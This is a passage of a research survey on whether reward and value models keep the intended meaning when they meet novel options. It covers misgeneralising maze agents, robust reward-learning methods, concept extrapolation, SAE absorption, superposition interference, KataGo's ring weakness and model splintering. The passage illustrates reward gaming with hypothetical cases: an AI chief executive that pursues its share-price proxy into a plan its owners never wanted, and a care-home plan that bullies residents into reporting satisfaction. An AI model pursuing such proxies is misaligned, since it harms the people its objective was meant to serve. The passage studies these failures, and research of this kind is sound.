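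Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession, for 3 million steps per goal. In part of the experiment, the training mazes contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

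The agents had little or no practice in choosing between these objects during training, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and assumed that these scores predict the agent's choices by the Bradley-Terry rule, as in reward models. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Each agent's choices in these novel mazes therefore mostly fit a single ranking of the objects. However, the scores summarise behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the agents or compare them with the critics' estimates.

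Shape usually had more influence than colour in the agents trained without distractors. The cross was the most influential shape, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had a much weaker preference for diamonds. This may explain why the agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour. Which feature has more influence seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours, so a general rule that shape beats colour would sometimes be wrong.

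Earlier training also affected later preferences. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred both blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage interfered with the second. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone, probably because it already pursued red things and training had little left to correct.

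Brown and Young turned these observations into a method of prediction, which they call latent policy gradients. They describe an object by a list φ that has a 1 for each of its features and a 0 for the rest. Its value to an agent is

V = φ · Sw,

where w is a list of ten numbers that changes during training and S is a fixed table. S records how readily agents learn about each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. The method doesn't train a network. It simulates the effect of training on w: each stage moves w in one direction until the value of the goal g reaches a target, 1/τ. (With a distractor in the maze, the direction also depends on the distractor.) If w starts at zero, another object φ′ then has the value

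V(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g).

The care home model is a small case of the same formula. With encoding strengths of 3 and 1, no spillover and τ = 1, an option with only the first feature gets 9/10. For the mazes, the fitted table implies that when training raises the value of a red cross, about 67% of the increase goes to the cross shape and 33% to red. For a red diamond, only 44% goes to the shape. These splits agree with the preferences of the two agents described above.

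The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share. The table gives the average gap between predicted and observed choices, measured as a KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. For the second column, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

| Method of prediction | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
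|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Latent policy gradients, last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Latent policy gradients, order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so knowing an agent's final training task isn't enough to predict its behaviour. The order of the stages matters less than the striking individual cases suggest. The gap between the last two rows shows that the model still fails to predict a good deal of each agent's behaviour. Part of the gap comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

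This is probably the best evidence so far that the outcome of such a separation can be predicted, and the method doesn't require inspecting the network. But to fit the table S, Brown and Young had to watch many similar agents choose between objects that separated colour from shape. Someone with one expensive value model would have to get that information from smaller models and hope that it carried over. We don't know how well it would, because Brown and Young used only one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent.

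### Attaching reasons to preferences

To train a model that follows the right feature, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, propose asking people why they prefer one option. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the stated reason into a direction. It then splits an option's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, using the same projection that Fein and colleagues used to remove length from a hidden state.

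Each part contributes to the score. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference by itself. The stricter version of the method also trains the remainder to contribute equally to both options' scores.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In some tasks the larger cube was always red during training, and in others it was always blue. Every comparison came with a stated reason, which was that the cube was larger. The models received either camera images or numbers describing the scene. The table shows how often the reward models ranked two attempts correctly after the experimenters swapped the colours. The ReCouPLe results use its stricter version.

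| Training | Picking up, numbers | Pulling, numbers | Picking up, images | Pulling, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.867 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 0.707 | 0.907 | 0.533 | 0.587 |
| Four tasks with reasons | 0.773 | 0.860 | 0.960 | 0.980 |

Chance would give a score of 0.5, so the image models in the first row were mostly choosing by colour. The same correlation lowered scores much less when the input was a list of numbers, as one would expect if colour is easier to learn from images than size, as satisfaction was in the care home model. Reasons helped a great deal with images but less with numbers, where they made the result for pulling slightly worse. Not every comparison needs a reason, since accuracy at picking up from numerical input was 0.783 with reasons on only a quarter of the pairs.

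The main attraction of ReCouPLe is that people only have to know the right reason when they make a comparison, not which other feature might mislead the model. But a reason is only a direction until training connects it to something in the options. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have represented redness along the "larger" direction and still satisfied every training requirement. The four tasks prevented this because the same reason applied to red cubes in two of them and blue cubes in the other two. The training data therefore separated size from color across tasks, though not within any single task. Hwang and colleagues also generated all the reasons with a program, and real people's reasons would be less reliable.

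### Separating causes from accompaniments

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without stated reasons. Their method, CausalRM, splits a reward model's hidden state into two sets of variables, which they call causal and non-causal. The read-out can use only the causal set. A second scoring layer learns to predict the human choices from the non-causal set, and training changes the network to make this layer fail. A further layer reconstructs the original hidden state from both sets, to keep the network from discarding information.

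To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen replies in a set of training conversations and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it equally often to good and bad replies. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. CausalRM's scores also hardly varied with the length of a mathematics solution. On data from other sources, its accuracy was 85.6% for mathematics and 62.3% for conversation, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the ordinary model.

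These are good results for a correlation with many exceptions, but they probably wouldn't extend to a perfect one. The second scoring layer removes whatever predicts the human choices from the non-causal set, and it can't distinguish features that cause those choices from features that only accompany them. If s always equals w, both predict the choices perfectly, and training would push both out of the non-causal set. Another part of the method penalises the causal set for carrying more information than it needs, so that set might then keep only the feature that is easier to encode. CausalRM doesn't need anyone to name the misleading feature in advance, but its training data must contain enough cases where that feature fails to predict the human choice.

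### Asking which reward was meant

Another approach, concept extrapolation, tries to list the different rewards that fit the training data. It grew out of Armstrong's concern with splintering. An algorithm looks for reward functions that agree on the familiar data but differ on new, unlabelled data, and a person then chooses between them. One motivating example is a system that had learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. The developers hope the algorithm would produce both a collapsed-lung detector and a drain detector, so that the hospital could choose the one it wanted.

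In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE, an algorithm of this kind, to the game that Langosco and colleagues had used. The agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two candidate rewards, one high at the right-hand end of the level and the other high at the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen reward.

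| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident, so standard training added only 3.6 points and ACE with a human choice added 16.2. The agent trained with ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to judge how much of the result depends on the game.

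An agent can combine the candidates instead of having a human choose between them, but the result depends on how it combines them. For the care home, the two candidates would be r = s and r = w. Their average gives the bullying plan a score of 0.5, which might be higher than the scores of many honest plans. Another rule, suggested in work on concept extrapolation, is to add the logarithms of the candidates. Since the logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, this rule would reject any plan with no wellbeing, however satisfied the residents claimed to be.

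ACE requires examples of the new situation before the agent acts in it, including some where the candidates disagree. The examples don't need labels, and nobody has to name the misleading feature beforehand. ACE also requires a person who can understand the question, and in CoinRun two pictures were enough for that. One otherwise sympathetic commenter doubted that this would work for an advanced system when abstract concepts that went together in training no longer did, because there might be no picture to show.

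## Can an internal concept change its meaning far from the training data?

In the games with coins and cheese, agents relied on features that had merely accompanied the goal in training. Researchers who have found the right feature could still mispredict the verdict on a novel option if the feature no longer represents the same thing there. This could happen even if the feature's label fits every familiar option they have checked and interventions confirm that it determines the verdict on those options.

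An internal concept can change its meaning far from the training data in several ways. The feature's computation may stay the same, but its label may have been right only for familiar inputs. Other features in the novel option may distort the feature's activation. Or people may not have settled whether the concept in the label applies to the new case, so they couldn't say what the correct activation would be. Closer inspection of the network can reveal a wrong label or a distorted activation, but it can't determine whether the concept applies when people haven't settled that.

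### Labels that fit only familiar inputs

Feature labels usually come from the inputs that activate a feature most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the label can depend on the choice of inputs. They passed about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model, and looked at single neurons in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. The neuron computed the same function on every dataset, but a researcher with only one of them would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

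Bolukbasi and colleagues then gave two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction. Finding a convincing pattern along a direction is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction.

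This seems to happen because each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space and neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to share a topic. To look for more general meanings, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Some directions keep their meaning across datasets, but most that look meaningful in one dataset do not.

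Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should give cleaner features than single neurons, but the usual check on the features' labels is weak. In this check, a language model uses a feature's label to predict when the feature will activate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which trained SAEs scored 0.90 on this check and SAEs with directions frozen at random values scored 0.87.

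An SAE can also introduce its own label errors. Suppose a reward model represents medical advice along a direction d₁ and the naming of a dose along a perpendicular direction d₂. In training, every reply that names a dose gives medical advice, although much medical advice names no dose. A dictionary with one feature for each direction would activate both features on a reply that names a dose. But SAE training penalises activations, so the SAE can learn to activate only one feature on these replies. The dose feature then represents d₁ + d₂, and the medical feature is inactive whenever a dose appears.

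The survey gives the general calculation. If the dose feature takes over a fraction δ of the medical direction, the SAE still reconstructs every familiar reply perfectly, and its average penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the share of replies with both properties and p₁₀ the share with medical advice only. The penalty falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, so training favours the takeover, which researchers call absorption.

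A reply that names a dose of tomato feed has the second property without the first, so its hidden state is just d₂. The dose feature activates, and with δ = 1 the SAE reconstructs the hidden state as d₁ + d₂. If the read-out has an alignment of −2 with d₁ and +1 with d₂, the model's score is +1, but attribution through the SAE gives −1. The score and the attribution agree on every familiar reply. The reward model treats doses as it always did, and the wrong prediction comes entirely from the SAE.

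The survey describes a clear example of absorption in a trained model, the small language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word activated instead. Ablating the specific feature lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 points, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. This is strong evidence, but only about one feature in one dictionary. Estimates of how often absorption happens depend on thresholds that researchers set by hand.

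### Counting around a loop

A mislabelled feature may also explain a well-known failure of a value model in the board game Go. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a network to estimate who will win from a given position. The network treats some ring-shaped groups as safe when the opponent is about to capture them.

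*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a hypothesis from David Wu, who created KataGo. Wu suggests that the network passes information along a group from stone to stone but can't detect when the information has returned to a stone it has already visited. The network would then count the same liberties several times.

In a simple invented example, each stone adds its own liberties to the number it receives from the stone behind it and passes the total on. In a line of eight stones with one liberty each, the last stone gets the correct total of 8. In a ring of eight such stones, the number keeps growing and reaches 24 after three trips round. A researcher who studied ordinary positions could label this quantity "number of liberties" and be right about every group without a loop. The network would still use it as a measure of safety in the ring, where the count is wrong.

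Confirming the hypothesis would require intervening on the suspected count inside the network. The weakness has at least proved hard to train away. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions. A new attacker, which built a larger and more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo made 65,536 search steps before a move. This fits Wu's account, since practice on some rings could correct the count for those shapes without teaching the network to detect loops in general.

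### Features in unfamiliar company

A feature with an accurate label can also go wrong, because networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was present only 10% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. If directions overlap, a later layer that reads one feature also picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

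Suppose a reward model should penalise three rare faults in a reply (a threat, a slur and a leaked password) but has only two dimensions to represent them. It represents each fault as a direction of length 1, with the three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. To read a fault, a later layer takes the dot product of the hidden state and that fault's direction. The dot product of any two different fault directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so the readings are as follows.

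| Faults in the reply | Threat reading | Slur reading | Password reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slur | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Threat and slur | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer has a detector for each fault, which subtracts a point when the reading exceeds 0.6. If no reply in the training data has more than one fault, the detectors make no mistakes on that data. But a reply with both a threat and a slur gives two readings of 0.5, so the detectors miss both faults and the reply gets the same score as a faultless one. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught both, but it works no better than 0.6 on the training data. If a reply has all three faults, their directions cancel, and no later layer could distinguish it from a faultless reply.

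Tests on familiar replies would all support the claim that a threat lowers the score by one point. The label "threat" is correct too, since earlier layers detect the threat in the mixed reply. A researcher could tell interference from a wrong label by deleting the slur, which would bring the threat's reading back to 1.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the general formula. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading of feature j is

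aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so most overlaps are much smaller than 0.5. If each overlap is 0.05 in size with a random sign, ten other features with an activation of 1 typically shift a feature's reading by about 0.16, and a hundred shift it by about 0.5. A single feature at 20 times that activation can shift the reading by 1, as much as if the feature being read were present. Options that combine unusually many features, or take one to an extreme, are therefore more prone to interference than familiar ones.

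Training also does the least to prevent interference between features that rarely occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference when two overlapping features are both present from interference when only one is. If two independent features each occur in one input in a thousand, exactly one of them occurs in about one input in 500, but both occur in only one in a million. In toy models, overlaps form mainly between features that rarely occur together. Two features that never occurred together in training can overlap heavily without raising the training loss, and a novel option may be the first input to contain both.

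Features that often occur together raise a different problem. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then recover lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks often represented related words with similar directions, especially when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. This overlap helped because the presence of "December" made "Christmas" easier to recover. They note that such cues become less accurate when the correlations differ from those in training.

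In the care home example from the previous section, a network could store satisfaction (s) and wellbeing (w) in one dimension and read each as (s + w)/2. Both readings are 0.5 for the bullying plan, so the model would assign the residents some wellbeing only because they reported satisfaction.

Interference affects verdicts in trained networks. Stevinson and colleagues studied image classifiers, where the overlaps are easy to measure because the last layer reads each class along a known direction. In small artificial networks, they used the overlaps to predict which slight change to an input would most easily alter the network's answer. An automatic search found changes close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). Classifiers trained on photographs also showed the predicted pattern, even without the narrow layer that the researchers had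 added to force more overlap.

Those changes came from a deliberate search, so they are weak evidence of how often interference distorts the verdict on an ordinary novel option. But developers also search when they use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many replies, and they may pick one whose score interference has raised. It would be useful to measure the overlaps in a reward model and test whether they predict which combinations of features it misjudges.

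### A direction that reverses during a conversation

In some experiments, it is hard to tell a wrong label from a change in what the network represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, paired with each answer, and fitted a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones using the model's hidden state. The classifier worked on new questions when no conversation came before them. After a short exchange in which the user announced "opposite day", the classifier rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

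The direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, rather than whether an answer was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction that also had to separate true from false answers on opposite day. In longer conversations, this direction still worked for basic science questions. But during a conversation about the model's own consciousness, it reversed for questions on that subject, and a conversation about chakras had a similar effect. This happened even when the model hadn't written its side of the conversation. A story that was clearly science fiction had a much weaker effect.

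Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role that the conversation calls for. The direction may always have represented what is true for the character who is speaking, in which case "factual" was the wrong label. Or it may have represented facts at first, and the conversation changed how the model encoded them. Because the weights are fixed, a complicated enough label will always fit, so the choice between these descriptions may not matter much. But to predict verdicts, researchers need a label they could have written down before seeing the conversation.

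These were chat models, not value models, but many reward models start out as chat models and have to score replies late in long conversations. Pushing the hidden state along one of these directions also had very different effects at different points in a conversation, so interventions may not carry over from one point to another.

### When the concept itself comes apart

In the examples so far, there was a right answer and the feature missed it. The reply contained a threat, and the ring of stones had eight liberties. Armstrong's idea of splintering also covers cases where the concept itself gives no clear answer.

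Armstrong describes an agent's picture of the world as a generalised model M = (F, Q). F is a set of features, such as the volume, temperature and pressure of a gas, and Q is a probability distribution that relates them. Model splintering happens when features that worked in one model stop working in the move to another. If this makes a value defined by those features unclear, Armstrong calls it value splintering, or reward splintering when the value is a reward function.

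A better model doesn't have to splinter the reward. Suppose a new model M* adds features to M, and each situation in M* becomes a situation in M if you ignore the added features. A reward R on the old features can then extend to a reward R* on the new ones, as long as the two agree wherever M applied. The reward splinters if several simple extensions disagree about situations that M* allows. In the care home, every score a·s + b·w with a + b = 1 extends the old idea of a good plan, but these scores disagree about the bullying plan.

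Armstrong also proposed a measure of reward splintering. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r is simple and fits the known data well. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that an agent could achieve by pursuing r alone. The measure is

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

For example, the candidates s and w might each have weight 0.5, with three possible plans that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on (s, w). The best plan for either candidate alone scores 1, so the first term is 1. The highest average score of any plan is 0.6, so the measure is 0.4. If the third plan scored (1, 1) instead, it would be best for both candidates and the measure would drop to 0, but their scores for the bullying plan would still differ by a full point. The measure detects conflicts over which plan to choose, which suits an agent, but a value model has to score the other plans as well.

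One reader of Armstrong's account thought that its link to unfamiliar inputs was weak, since a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat without acquiring any new features. Armstrong replied that ideas for dealing with one situation may work for the other. The objection does apply to a value model with fixed weights, because its features are the same on every input. If something splinters in that case, it is usually the concept that people used to label a feature, and the model still returns a score.

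### The AI chief executive

To illustrate the problem, Armstrong imagines an AI that runs a company and has learned to maximise its share price from examples of good and bad decisions by chief executives. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, built partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The AI has planned what happens next. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, but the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts very well.

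In the training examples, the share price and the shareholders' benefit went together, but the plan separates them. This is surprising but not much of a moral puzzle, because someone could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare that with the value of the lost shares. A researcher could also check whether the AI's value model bases its score on a feature for the price or one for the owners' benefit.

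It is harder to say whether making the bears was right. Armstrong is uneasy about the human tissue, notes that people already keep less sentient animals as pets, and wants to know more about what the bears feel and want. Suppose researchers have labelled one of the value model's features "harm to persons", and its activation on the bear plan is 0.3. They can trace exactly how that activation affects the score. But they can't say whether 0.3 is correct, or whether the feature still means the same thing, until people decide whether a semi-sentient bear counts as a person.

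Friedrich Waismann named this property of concepts "open texture" in a 1945 paper and distinguished it from vagueness. Words like "heap" and "pink" are vague because their use already fluctuates. "Gold" has a definite use, but something could still turn up that this use doesn't settle. "Mother" was just as definite until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can fix how such a term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all.

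*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for, among other things, not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The bears raise both kinds. Whether they feel pain may be an undiscovered fact, and a better-informed value model might get it right. If everyone knew all the facts about the bears and still disagreed about whether they were persons, more information would not help the model.

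### Could a capable model refine its concepts?

One reply is that a capable model might learn to handle new cases, as people usually do. Stuart Armstrong partly agrees. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places ontological shifts at one end of a continuum and, at the other, a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. Energy also had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics, but the everyday idea of temperature split into a physical quantity and the sensation of warmth.

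Moral concepts can also survive such changes. Armstrong traces a fairly direct line from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women, although the statement's writers did not intend this. Human rights have also been fairly easy to extend, partly because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear. Armstrong thinks they would have been harder to extend if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers.

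Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked whether any concept could ever be safe, since a value might in principle reverse as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reached a certain length. Armstrong answered that splintering happens constantly, but that we can ignore sudden reversals unless some evidence points to them. This seems reasonable for the blockchain, but it doesn't help much with the bears, where there is evidence on both sides. Armstrong sees the question of how well human values can extend to very different circumstances as mostly experimental.

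Armstrong is more sceptical that people keep the same values through such changes, and gives contraception as an example. People once valued sex and having children as a bundle, and contraception let them have one without the other. Most people today would say that this respected what their ancestors really cared about. Some disagree, and a survey taken before modern contraception would probably have produced mixed answers. Armstrong concludes that people partly decide afterwards which of their old values were the true ones.

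The critic in that exchange thought that human learning has some mechanism for handling such shifts well, and that researchers should identify it. Armstrong agreed that people handle them quite well, but doubted that the human method would keep working as far as superintelligence. Some researchers expect different minds to settle on similar concepts because of how the world is structured, an idea known as natural abstractions.

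Even a model that refined its concepts sensibly would be hard to predict from its old features. When "benefit to shareholders" splits into share price and everything else that shareholders enjoy, the old feature's weight isn't enough to predict how much weight each new one will get. Researchers could test how the model handles smaller splits of the same kind, although it might handle larger ones differently.

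## Can circuits that were idle in training decide a new verdict?

A feature can keep both its meaning and its weight in the score on a novel option and still not settle the verdict, because another part of the network may start to contribute there. Suppose a value model scores replies by their length x, in hundreds of words:

r(x) = x − 5·max(0, x − 3).

Every reply in the training data has x between 0 and 3. The second term is zero in that range, so the score is x. Removing the unit that computes max(0, x − 3) therefore doesn't change the score of any training reply. But at x = 5 the unit outputs 2, the second term subtracts 10, and the score is −5. Without the unit, the score would be 5.

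This unit's weight has no effect on the training loss, so it keeps its initial value. If the weight were k instead of 5, the score at x = 5 would be 5 − 2k. But many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If it removed 0.1% of k per step, k would fall from 5 to about 0.25 in 3,000 steps, and the score at x = 5 would be about 4.5.

The unit is easy to spot in a formula this short. In a large network, researchers usually test familiar inputs and look for components that are active or whose removal changes the output. Those methods can't rule out that other components will contribute to a new verdict.

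A circuit can also be active in training without affecting any verdict there. One circuit might add 2 to a score while another subtracts 2, and the two might stop cancelling on a novel option. Such circuits also count as idle here, since removing both at once changes nothing in training. An idle circuit can sometimes help. If replies of 500 words are mostly padding, the unit in the example may improve the model's verdicts.

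### Where idle circuits could come from

An idle circuit may be left over from an earlier stage of training. A reward model might first learn that longer replies usually win and later learn a better rule that covers the same pairs. Once the length circuit no longer affects which reply wins, fitting the preference data doesn't require removing it.

The backups that compensate for ablated components are another candidate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported them among a language model's attention layers during factual recall, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found them for many individual attention heads across several model sizes and families. Networks aren't ablated in ordinary use, but a novel option might lack whatever the main circuit responds to, and the backup could then have more influence on the verdict.

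It is disputed whether these backups are really idle beforehand. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to switch on were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network. They gave four chat models true and false versions of the same statements and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to full reversal (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

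E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component that switched on only when the signal disappeared would give a flat line and then a rise. Of the 81 testable components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. If own is 1 and γ is −2, a component contributes −1 in the intact network, which works against the verdict, and +1 with the signal at zero. An experimenter who measured only those two points might well conclude that a backup had switched on.

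If this account is right, researchers could find many apparent backups by studying the intact network on familiar options. But the account does not rule out other idle circuits. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight line also held only for signal strengths within the natural range, so an option that pushes the signal outside that range could produce a different response.

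The pretrained language model inside a reward model is probably the largest source of idle circuits. It learned from an enormous range of text, but developers may then adjust it on only about 80,000 pairs of replies. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) describe a head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that does almost nothing on Wikipedia text. The weights a head gives to tokens must add up to 1, so this head stays idle by putting most of its weight on a token that contributes very little. On computer code, it attends to other tokens, and zeroing its output makes the model's predictions clearly worse.

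Guo and colleagues found that many other heads depend on context in this way. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring a head's output as well as where it attends, because heads can be inactive in more than one sense.

The head in Llama 2 was idle on prose but had plenty of training on code, so it presumably does something useful on code. Its effect on a reward model's score is less clear, because the read-out is new and preference pairs can fit its weights only for the activations that occur in those pairs. If the pairs contained no code, the head's effect on the score for code could be as arbitrary as k in the example.

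Tests of finished reward models suggest that the pretrained network can still affect verdicts after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

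In one case, a developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assign to such words before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference "surprisingly durable".

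One-word answers to questions like these are unlike most replies in preference data, so they are probably novel options. But the result doesn't show that the circuits responsible were idle in preference training. They could have been active throughout without causing enough errors for training to change them.

### Two rules for the same brackets

A more direct test requires models small enough to train by the hundred. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The equal-count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

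| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | First-symbol rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid | valid | valid | yes |
| `((()` | invalid | invalid | valid | yes |
| `)))(` | invalid | invalid | invalid | yes |
| `())(` | valid | invalid | valid | no |
| `)(()` | valid | invalid | invalid | no |

The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay and random seeds. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 strings like those in the last two rows, where the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

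The models' judgments on these new strings formed clusters, one following the equal-count rule and another mostly following the nested rule. Only three models applied the nested rule to every string, and models with one layer never learned it. Chance also had a large effect. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or the training data order shifted a model's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 points.

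The third cluster is the most relevant to idle circuits. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This first-symbol rule would correctly classify only 75% of familiar strings, so the models can't have been relying on it alone for those strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. Two observations support this. All the one-layer models with weight decay ended up following the equal-count rule, as expected if decay removes leftover circuits. Many one-layer models that ended up following the equal-count rule also seem to have applied the first-symbol rule to new strings earlier in training.

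However, nobody located the circuit, and a simpler explanation is that the model could accept a string only if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule classifies every familiar string correctly, since the valid ones all begin with an opening bracket and the invalid ones all have unequal counts. On the new strings the counts are always equal, so the first bracket alone decides the verdict. The check on the first bracket would then have been active all along, with nothing suppressing it. On either account, the check decides every new verdict, but removing it should change no familiar one.

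### When ablation misleads

Li and colleagues also found that in many of the deeper models, some attention heads distinguished the positions that violate the nested rule, where there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. Violation-detecting heads attended more to these positions. Sign-matching heads did so only if the last bracket was at such a position, and otherwise attended more to the other positions.

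The experimenters tested whether the verdicts depended on these patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effects on new strings were often large, and their correlation with the effects on familiar strings was just 0.24, so an ablation's effect on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on new ones.

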